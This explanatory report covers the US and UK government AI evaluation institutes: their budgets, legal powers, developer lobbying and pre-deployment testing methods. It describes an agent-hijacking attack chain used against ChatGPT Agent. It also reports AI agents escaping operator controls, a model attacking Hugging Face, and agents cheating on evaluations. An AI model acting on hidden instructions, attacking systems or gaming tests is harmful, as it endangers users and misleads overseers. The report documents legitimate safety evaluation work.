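# Why AI developers lobby for government AI testing: the US AI Safety Institute and its UK counterpart

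## What is a government AI evaluation institute?

A government AI evaluation institute is a public body that tests artificial intelligence models, chiefly for dangerous capabilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards. The United States and the United Kingdom each set one up in 2023. Both deal mainly with frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, in which the institute examines a model before its public release, with the developer's consent.

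Several frontier developers have lobbied to make the American institute permanent and to give it more money, although companies do not usually ask for more official scrutiny of their products. OpenAI had asked policymakers for more funding and support for the institute by August 2026, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). Some of the best-known people in technology have fought such scrutiny. In late May 2026 the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order under which developers could volunteer their most capable models for government review. It cancelled the event after what *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes as an overnight pressure campaign by people including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former AI czar.

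Why AI developers lobby for government testing depends in good part on what the institutes can do to a company. Asking for a better-equipped tester is a serious risk for a developer only if the tester can keep its products off the market.

### Evaluations, and why a developer's own may not be enough

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. To find out whether a model would help a novice make a toxic chemical, officials could recruit people with no laboratory training, split them randomly into two groups, and give everyone the same planning task. One group can use the internet, and the other can use both the internet and the model. Chemists grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. If the second group does much better, the gap estimates how much the model helps beyond what a search engine offers. A cheaper version skips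 the volunteers and asks the model the chemistry questions directly. This measures what the model can produce but doesn't show whether a beginner could use it.

A model that refuses such a request may comply once somebody finds the right wording, so evaluators want to know what it could do if it didn't refuse. For this reason, developers frequently give the US institute versions with weakened safeguards or none. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute, mentions this practice in its May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

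The design of a test can decide its result. One example is the testing of AI agents, which are models that carry out long series of steps without a person prompting each one. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass such a test despite making a serious mistake along the way. He added that there is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

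A developer that tests its own model chooses the task, the graders and the score that counts as worrying, and its interest in launching the product could bias those choices. Even a developer acting in good faith may fail to think of an attack that an outsider would try. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, points out that the technical documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models all list vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, which is fair evidence that outside testing helps.

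Hiring a private evaluator solves only part of the problem, because AI companies can limit the firm's access or stop using it, as the Associated Press notes. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that claims about AI safety rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they pick. "Entirely" is too strong, since NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations by the US institute by May 2026. A developer does not choose or pay a government tester, though it still decides whether to give the tester access.

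### Measuring, advising and regulating

In US car safety, one agency both measures the danger and regulates the product. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. The US AI Safety Institute measures the dangers of AI, writes voluntary standards and advises the rest of government, but it does not regulate, which would mean issuing binding rules and punishing those who break them.

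The US institute evaluates both American and foreign AI systems. According to its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in rival states' models, and has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

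A standard is an agreed specification or method, and a voluntary one is binding only if a law or contract adopts it. In autumn 2026 the institute and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov, these include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before the agents resume work, and notifying government. Companies also contribute through a NIST consortium of about 280 organisations that advises on how to measure AI. It is hard to judge how much the members shape the results, because NIST has not published records of the group's meetings or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

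As an adviser, the institute convenes a taskforce of experts from other agencies and works with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence departments. Other officials can easily ignore its advice. In 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The institute seems to have tested the models days before they went offline, and its head was reportedly briefed on what they could do, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. The federal government can therefore stop a model in some circumstances, but in this case it acted through other officials, under a law unrelated to the institute.

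The US institute cannot block a release, fine a company or compel access to a model. A federal body needs authority from Congress to do these things, and Congress has not written the institute's duties into law. It gets access to models through agreements that developers sign voluntarily. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to it.

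President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, a revived version of one he had shelved in May, left this unchanged. It set up a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, decides which models fall under it, while NIST only consults on the design of the tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that participation was still voluntary when the White House finished the framework in August. The order, as quoted by Lennett, says that nothing in it authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement, and Congress remains free to create one. This is narrower than the explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing that National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes.

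Some members of Congress want to give the government power to hold back AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A second bill, the American AI Security Act of November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release, under rules written by the Commerce Department. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA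 Resources* explains. Both bills would give the power to hold back a system to a security agency rather than to the institute at NIST.

According to Transformer, the UK institute has more money and staff than its US counterpart but also lacks direct regulatory powers. It still appears to have more influence within its own government. It feeds its findings into regulators' work and partners with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. This influence depends on ministers and officials wanting to hear the results.

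### A small office inside NIST, with three names

NIST is a non-regulatory measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. It produces reference measurements, test methods and technical guidelines, and leaves enforcement to others. In slides from March, NIST (2026) placed the institute beside its Information Technology Laboratory, which runs its own AI programme. The Associated Press calls the institute an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its independence is limited. In November 2026 the head of NIST was also the institute's acting director.

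The institute's location in the Commerce Department matters because the department exists to promote economic growth, and the institute's official duties reflect that mission. Besides testing American models for danger, it serves as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and NIST also charges it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, partly because the growth mission could conflict with safety.

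Both institutes have changed their names, and for a time they shared one.

| From | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US AI Safety Institute (AISI) | AI Safety Institute (AISI) |
| February 2025 | no change | AI Security Institute (AISI) |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | no change |
| Autumn 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | no change |

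When the Commerce Department renamed the US institute, it said innovators would no longer be "limited by these standards", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The institute had always relied on voluntary agreements, so there was little regulation to lift. The institute's core work of testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

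The third name followed a White House order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The new term has the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, so the institute's subject did not change. A House bill would give the institute a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and bring back the initials CAISI.

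### Authorization and appropriation

The Commerce Department could rename the institute without asking Congress because no statute establishes it. Developers who want the institute to be permanent are asking for an authorization, an act of Congress that gives a body a legal basis and may set a ceiling on its funding. The money comes from an appropriation, a separate act that usually covers one year.

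The House bill, from California Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, would authorize $20 million a year for the institute for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, so the institute was already receiving public money without an authorization of its own. If the bill became law, Congress could still appropriate less than $20 million, or nothing, in any given year. The House Science Committee backed the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte proposed raising the figure to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that in February 2026 a bipartisan group of senators had introduced its own bill to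 put the institute into law.

According to Transformer, Obernolte's bill would in effect let the institute continue its current work with more stability and a little more money. Authorization would also make the institute harder for a hostile administration to abolish, but would not by itself make it a regulator. For a developer, supporting the bill and supporting a larger budget are therefore separate requests, and neither is a request for testing that can stop a release.

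### What counts as lobbying

American law defines lobbying narrowly. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations that pay people to contact lawmakers or senior officials must, above certain thresholds, register and file regular reports. They must report how much they spent and which subjects or bills they raised, but they do not have to disclose which side they took. An organisation that lists a bill on AI testing may therefore have supported it, opposed it or tried to change one clause.

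Registered lobbying alone would therefore reveal little about why developers back a public tester. The question is better served by a broader definition of lobbying that also includes public letters to Congress, formal comments that companies submit when government asks for views, and policy proposals that they publish themselves. These documents do state a position, but they are limited as evidence because companies write them for an audience and choose which reasons to give.

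Private pressure of the kind Lennett describes is also lobbying in the ordinary sense, but it may leave no public document, and outsiders tend to learn of it only when somebody talks to a reporter. Signing a testing agreement, by contrast, shows only that a company will cooperate with the institute on the present terms, not that it wants government review to grow. Musk's company xAI signed such an agreement on 5 May 2026, but later that month Musk was reportedly among those urging the president to drop the order on voluntary review.

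## How were the US and UK institutes founded and funded?

Some AI developers are asking Congress to increase the US institute's very small budget. The institute had an appropriation of up to $10 million in fiscal 2026, while its UK counterpart has £66 million a year. This gap dates from the first week of November 2023, when both institutes began. The British government already had money for its institute, while the Biden administration announced the US institute before Congress had approved any funding for it.

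### Britain: money first

In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government put £100 million into a new Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that other products can be built on. The aim was partly industrial at first, as ministers wanted Britain to have its own capability in the technology and public services to adopt it safely. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, as chair. Under him the group turned to the dangers of the most capable models, and by September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce.

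The £100 million was start-up money rather than an annual budget, and it let Hogarth start recruiting researchers at once. The taskforce was part of a government department, so ministers could create it, fund it and change its purpose without a new law.

Sunak then hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and several developers made a non-binding agreement that governments should be able to test their models before release. At the summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into a lasting body, the AI Safety Institute. Now called the AI Security Institute, it still lists Hogarth as its chair, and its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning.

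The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept its Conservative predecessor's institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It also brought the institute closer to policing and defence. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* lists the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory among the institute's partners. A new team would study criminal uses of AI, including making images of child sexual abuse.

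*UK AI Security Institute established*, published by the defence industry trade association ADS, carries the announcement, including a statement from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said that Anthropic would keep working with the institute to evaluate AI capabilities, and that he looked forward to exploring how Claude, the company's AI assistant, could help British agencies improve public services. Anthropic was therefore presenting itself to the same government both as a company to test and as a possible supplier. A developer can have an interest in both testing and government business, though the statement doesn't show that Anthropic cooperated with testing in order to win business.

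In June 2025 the government's Spending Review gave the UK institute £240 million, according to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025). The law firm added that the institute was to become an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so the £240 million comes to £80 million a year if it covers three years, or £60 million if it covers four. The institute itself reports £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff.

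### The United States: an institute without a budget

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, under a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November, and the Commerce Department placed it inside NIST.

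A president can set up an office this way, but only Congress can fund it. The institute began a month into fiscal 2024, and Congress did not settle NIST's budget for that year until March 2024. The institute's work was new to NIST and expensive. Congress gave the agency up to $10 million to start the institute but cut its overall budget by nearly 12%, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*.

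Representatives Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had asked for another $10 million but did not get it. The extra money would have brought the institute's starting funds to $20 million, the amount Obernolte's bill would authorize from fiscal 2027.

The institute's second $10 million came from outside the annual budget. The General Services Administration, which manages property and purchasing for the federal government, announced the award in July 2024 in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*. Agencies normally use the Technology Modernization Fund to replace old computer systems. Stevens called the institute's award a "one-time grant", while Transformer calls it a loan. The fund generally expects agencies to pay back at least part of what they receive, so "loan" is probably closer. Either way, Stevens had a good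 point when she told FedScoop that the institute needed consistent appropriations, because researchers hired with one-off money still have to be paid after it runs out.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Developers no longer had to report their test results, but the institute survived. Its funding was $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

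Even flat funding was uncertain for fiscal 2026, because the administration had asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million from the previous year's level, MeriTalk reported. Congress rejected that cut, and the deal its negotiators published in January 2026 provided $55 million for NIST's AI research, including the institute's share. The deal also required the agency to evaluate both American and Chinese AI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*.

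Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the deal, which set "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million for the institute. Later accounts often drop the "up to", which made the $10 million a maximum. One example is an April 2026 letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organisations that wanted more money for NIST.

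In the same year, NIST's research account included $405.3 million for one-off projects that members of Congress had chosen, about forty times the institute's appropriation.

### Fiscal 2027

The administration's fiscal 2027 request would greatly increase the institute's funding while cutting NIST's overall budget by more than half. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $853.9 million for the whole agency, down from $1.847 billion. Much of the cut comes from ending the one-off projects, but quantum science would also lose $29.5 million and biotechnology $20.4 million. Artificial intelligence is the only programme that would grow by more than inflation, from $56 million to $73 million and from 93 positions to 127.

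NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), a set of slides, shows the institute's budget rising from $11 million to $28 million, which accounts for the whole $17 million increase in NIST's AI funding. The rest of NIST's AI work stays at $45 million. The $11 million baseline is $1 million above the ceiling that Congress had set for 2026. NIST justifies the increase as a way to speed up innovation, spread American AI around the world and secure American dominance over foreign competitors. A developer could support a bigger budget on those grounds without wanting stricter testing.

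The White House's request to more than double the institute's budget also makes the companies' lobbying weaker evidence of their motives. By August 2026, OpenAI was on record as wanting more money for the institute, but by then the administration wanted the same, so OpenAI risked little by supporting an increase.

Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), reported in May, would provide $725 million for NIST's research programmes outside the one-off projects, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. That is slightly less than the administration's $729 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill (2026), dated 12 November, would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice,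 Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The Senate figure covers the whole agency, so the two totals are not comparable. Neither shows what the institute would get, because in 2026 Congress set its share in the statement accompanying the bill.

Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. A temporary law from September funds military construction until 11 December, largely at the previous year's level, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), which cites the Congressional Research Service. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes science budgets as still unsettled under the same deadline. The US institute therefore seems to have started its fourth budget year without an increase in its regular funding.

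| Period | Institute | Sum | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK | £100m | Start-up money for the taskforce | UK government announcement |
| Fiscal 2024 | US | up to $10m | Appropriated | FedScoop |
| Fiscal 2024 | US | further $10m | Request from two House members; not granted | FedScoop |
| July 2024 | US | $10m | One-off award, probably a loan | GSA |
| Fiscal 2025 | US | $10m | Appropriated | FedScoop |
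| June 2025 | UK | £240m | Allocated for several years | Osborne Clarke |
| Fiscal 2026 | US | up to $10m | Appropriated | Federal Budget IQ |
| Current | UK | £66m a year | Annual budget | AI Security Institute |
| Fiscal 2027 | US | $28m | Request from the administration; undecided | NIST |

### Six, eight or ten times as much?

Supporters of the US institute often compare its budget with the British one, but their figures differ. Transformer says that the UK institute has almost six times the funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says it has about eight times as much. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, claims that the UK institute has ten times the funding and staff. Its statement is in the Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of endorsements for a Senate bill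 on the US institute.

The differences come mostly from what each writer counts as the American budget. The table below divides £66 million by four possible versions of that budget, at two assumed exchange rates.

| American budget | £1 = $1.25 | £1 = $1.35 |
|---|---|---|
| $10m: the 2026 appropriation alone | 8.3 times | 8.9 times |
| $11m: NIST's own baseline for 2026 | 7.5 times | 8.1 times |
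| $15m: the appropriation plus half the fund's award | 5.5 times | 5.9 times |
| $28m: the request for fiscal 2027 | 2.9 times | 3.2 times |

Transformer spreads the Technology Modernization Fund's $10 million loan over two years and adds half of it to the $10 million appropriation, for a 2026 budget of $15 million. At $1.35 to the pound, that gives its ratio of "almost six". The Associated Press counts only the appropriation, which makes one-eighth a reasonable approximation. The loan affects the comparison much more than the exchange rate does.

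Ten is harder to reach, because the pound would have to be worth about $1.52 or the British budget would have to be larger than £66 million. The claim holds if the Spending Review money covers three years, since £80 million a year comes to $108 million at the higher rate. SIIA did not show its calculation and was arguing for a bill at the time, so its figure deserves the least weight.

The loan may not belong in 2026. GSA announced it in July 2024, and NIST's accounts show a transfer of $4.3 million from GSA for IT modernization in fiscal 2025 and none in fiscal 2026. The entry does not mention the institute, so the transfer may have been for something else. If it was part of the loan, some of the money arrived earlier than Transformer's calculation suggests, although NIST could have saved it for the following year. The two countries' budget years also start at different times, the American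 one in October and the British one in April.

The UK institute has eight or nine times the regular funding of the US institute, and perhaps six times what the US institute could spend in 2026. That gap could change quickly. The US institute would have about a third of the British budget if Congress gave it $28 million. If it received another $10 million and no loan, it would have a third less to spend than Transformer's figure of $15 million.

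These ratios compare two offices, not the two governments' total spending on understanding AI. NIST had $56 million for all its AI work in fiscal 2026, and the NSA and the Department of Energy have their own resources. The British figure of £66 million does not appear to include the public supercomputers that the institute can use.

Staff numbers are even less certain. Transformer says the UK institute has more than three times as many people as the US institute, while SIIA says it has ten times as many. Applied to the UK institute's roughly 100 technical staff, Transformer's ratio would imply about thirty people in similar jobs at the US institute, and SIIA's about ten. If the 34 new positions in the 2027 request all go to the US institute, as the money does, its technical staff would at least double on either estimate.

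### What the money buys

Frontier developers often want to hire the same people who can test frontier models well. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science and technology official, told a House hearing in July 2026 that these experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the institute to recruit them for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government, and said this would take resources. The 2027 request works out at about $470,000 for each new position. That money presumably also has to cover computing and other running costs, and federal pay rules limit how much of it NIST can offer as salary.

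Even with more money, the institute could face a limit on hiring. Obernolte's bill would cap its number of "critical technical experts", and he proposed an amendment to lift the cap but withdrew it, according to Roll Call. Transformer writes that the institute, though small, is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment (making models act as their designers intend). A small team loses a lot when one such person leaves.

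Computing power is the next large cost. An American developer that submits a model can run it on its own machines while the institute sends in questions. But Congress has told NIST to evaluate Chinese models too, and officials would not want to send questions about weapons to a company in China, so they need to run downloaded copies themselves. Testing agents is also expensive, because one attempt at a task may take hours and evaluators need many attempts to get a reliable result.

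The UK institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It shares these machines with other researchers and cannot spend the £1.5 billion itself. According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Britain has launched a supercomputer called Isambard-AI in Bristol and committed £2 billion to expand its computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. The United States also has powerful public machines, but mostly in departments other than the one that houses its institute. Some lawmakers have considered moving the institute to the Department of Energy, partly because of that department's resources, which include a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

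Some questions about biological weapons or hacking draw on classified information, so staff need security clearances, approved rooms and computers with no connection to the outside. They also have to protect the models, especially versions without safeguards, and contain agents that might attack other systems during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, and Obernolte cited the attack as proof that the institute's work was urgent. A secure room costs about the same whether officials test three models in it or thirty, so a small institute spends proportionately more on security.

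Some evidence suggests that the UK's funding has produced better results. According to Transformer, developers' documents credit the UK institute with finding vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, but list none found by the US institute. This comparison isn't conclusive, because developers decide which findings to list and the US institute may have reported some privately.

### Why Britain spends more

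The UK institute is larger than the US one, even though most frontier developers are American, partly for constitutional reasons. A British prime minister with a majority in Parliament can decide to fund something and be fairly sure of getting the money, as Sunak did in April 2023. Biden needed the agreement of Congress, which was cutting NIST's budget at the time.

Britain also had more to gain from an institute than the United States did, though this is an inference from its position and its ministers have not said so. It has little control over companies based in California. By offering them skilled testers, it could learn what their models can do and gain some influence. The American government has other ways to influence its own companies, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic, and it can benefit from British work because the two institutes have agreed to share research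 and testing.

By 2026, political opposition only partly explained the institute's limited funding, because the administration and senior members of both parties favoured a larger budget. Kratsios told the July hearing that the institute would benefit from more resources. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported Obernolte's withdrawn $100 million amendment, and Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted more than the bill provides. A company therefore gives up very little by joining them. The institute had still not received a larger appropriation by mid-November 2026.

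## What happens when a developer submits a model for government testing?

A developer that submits a model usually lets an institute use it for a limited period before release. The institute runs its tests and tells the developer privately what it found. The developer then decides whether to change anything and when to launch. The public may or may not see a summary later.

The best-documented example is from autumn 2024, when the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model far weaker than those of 2026. The test is still a useful guide because, according to two people who spoke to Transformer, the US institute has continued testing much as it did under the Biden administration.

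### The agreement

The US institute could test Sonnet because Anthropic had signed a memorandum of understanding with it less than eight weeks before the model's release. OpenAI signed a similar one, and the government announced both on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

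NIST's slides from March 2026 list three things that such a memorandum provides. The institute gets "privileged access" to models, it can share its results confidentially so that the developer can improve its safeguards, and the developer waives its terms of service. The waiver matters because evaluators have to try to defeat a model's safeguards, and developers generally forbid customers to do this and may ban those who do.

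The Trump administration later renegotiated these agreements. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five. It said the existing partnerships now reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the work with OpenAI and Anthropic was continuing under updated memoranda. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering requiring official clearance for new models.

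In 2024 the stated purpose was safety research, but the 2026 announcement stressed national security, voluntary product improvements and the state of international competition in AI. It is hard to know how much the terms themselves changed because, as *US to evaluate upcoming models* points out, the administration did not disclose them. The administration also did not say what controls, if any, might follow a bad result. Later in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explaining why, Transformer reports.

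By then the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. NIST seems to include tests after release in that total, so it isn't a count of models checked before launch. The total also doesn't show how thorough each test was.

### What the evaluators receive

Evaluators work with several versions of a model. They measure its capabilities using a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests. They test its safeguards by attacking the product with all or only some of its protections switched on.

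Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models at every level of protection, from none to the full set of safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Testers could develop an attack against the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. They also saw internal documents about how the safeguards worked and live scores from the company's classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Testers could use the scores to see how close a failed attack had come to succeeding.

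OpenAI gave the UK institute similar help in 2025. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) lists prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor its products. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts.

Inside access makes testing faster, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. As OpenAI notes, a real attacker would have none of these advantages, so some of the flaws the UK institute found would be much harder for a criminal to discover. But a criminal may have months to look for a flaw after release, while the institute may have only a short time before it. If an evaluator tries to break a model's safeguards and fails, that is therefore only weak reassurance unless the evaluator had unusually good access.

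### Choosing and running the tests

For Sonnet, the institutes covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. They ran separate tests and compared the model with three others: its own predecessor, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes four methods:

- In question answering, another model usually graded the answers, and people who knew the correct ones checked the grading.
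- For agent tasks, the evaluators put the model in a virtual environment with software tools and let it work until it succeeded or ran out of steps.
- Scientific experts watched the model at work to judge its strengths and weaknesses.
- Machine learning specialists tried to make it answer malicious requests, a practice known as red teaming.

A few weeks later the institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way, but without the tests of safeguards. The version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, and warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Testing before release can understate what a product can do, because the evaluators may be working with a worse version than the public gets.

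Automatic grading has a different weakness, because an agent may find a way to score well without doing the task. Someone therefore has to read at least some of the records of what the agent did. The US institute has published research on how agents try to cheat in standard evaluations, according to NIST's slides.

Other agencies helped the US institute test o1. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency worked on the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security worked on the biology tests. The institute had formally brought these agencies together in November 2024 in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The other founding members were the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy, with ten of its national laboratories. The taskforce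 also covers nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

The newsletter *US to evaluate upcoming models* says the TRAINS taskforce will evaluate the models. NIST describes a looser arrangement: the institute holds the agreements, people from other agencies may join a test, and the taskforce regularly provides feedback. One of its stated goals is to pass findings to the rest of the national security community. A developer that submits a model is therefore also telling military and intelligence agencies what the model can do.

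The 2026 agreements allow tests in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret questions and answers. Government evaluators probably add the most here, because most developers would struggle to run such tests themselves. But the developer may learn only that its model did badly, without seeing the questions it failed.

### Results of the 2024 tests

The US institute gave Sonnet 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 13 (32.5%), one fewer than the best of the other models (35%). OpenAI's o1 solved 18 (45%), including three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had written privately. Private challenges are valuable because the public ones, and their solutions, may be in a model's training data.

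A month later, the institutes compared o1 with the same four models from the Sonnet exercise, so the best score among those four should have stayed about the same, but on some tests it did not.

| Test | Institute | Best of the four models, November 2024 report | Best of the same four, December 2024 report | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges | US | 35% | 35% | 45% |
| "Apprentice" hacking tasks | UK | 36% | 46% | 36% |
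| Improving machine learning models | US | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 67% | 50% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 58% | 57% |

Three of the five best scores changed by eight to eleven points, even though the models were the same. The institutes may have changed the tasks or the software that let the models use tools, and some of the change may be chance. NIST warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error. A ten-point gap between two models in these reports is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable than the other. The three cryptography challenges are better evidence of a new ability, because they are specific tasks that o1 could do and the other models could not.

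The US institute found that Sonnet scored well below human experts on most sets of multiple-choice biology questions. When the evaluators gave it access to specialist biology software, it did better and at times beat the experts. A developer that tested only the model itself would have missed this. The UK institute also tested Sonnet's biological abilities but chose not to publish the results.

The findings on safeguards were the least comfortable for Anthropic. The US institute tried publicly known ways to get round them, and most worked. The UK institute added some methods of its own and found that testers could "routinely" circumvent the safeguards. Anthropic received the findings before the launch and released the model anyway. That was defensible, since the model's dangerous abilities were modest and other companies' safeguards had similar weaknesses. NIST also cautioned that these results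 alone could not determine the model's risks.

### From finding to repair

By 2025 the institutes were doing more to help developers find and fix specific flaws. In July of that year the US institute tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. Early access helped the institute's team understand how the system was built, and the team then attacked the released product.

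The team found two previously unknown security flaws, which at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they were logged in. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

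This is the clearest public example of the US institute finding something a developer had missed, though the details come from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) endorses the account in general terms and refers readers to the companies' own posts. The institute contributed expertise in both conventional hacking and the behaviour of AI agents, which the attack required. But it attacked a product that was already on sale, so users had the flawed version until it was repaired.

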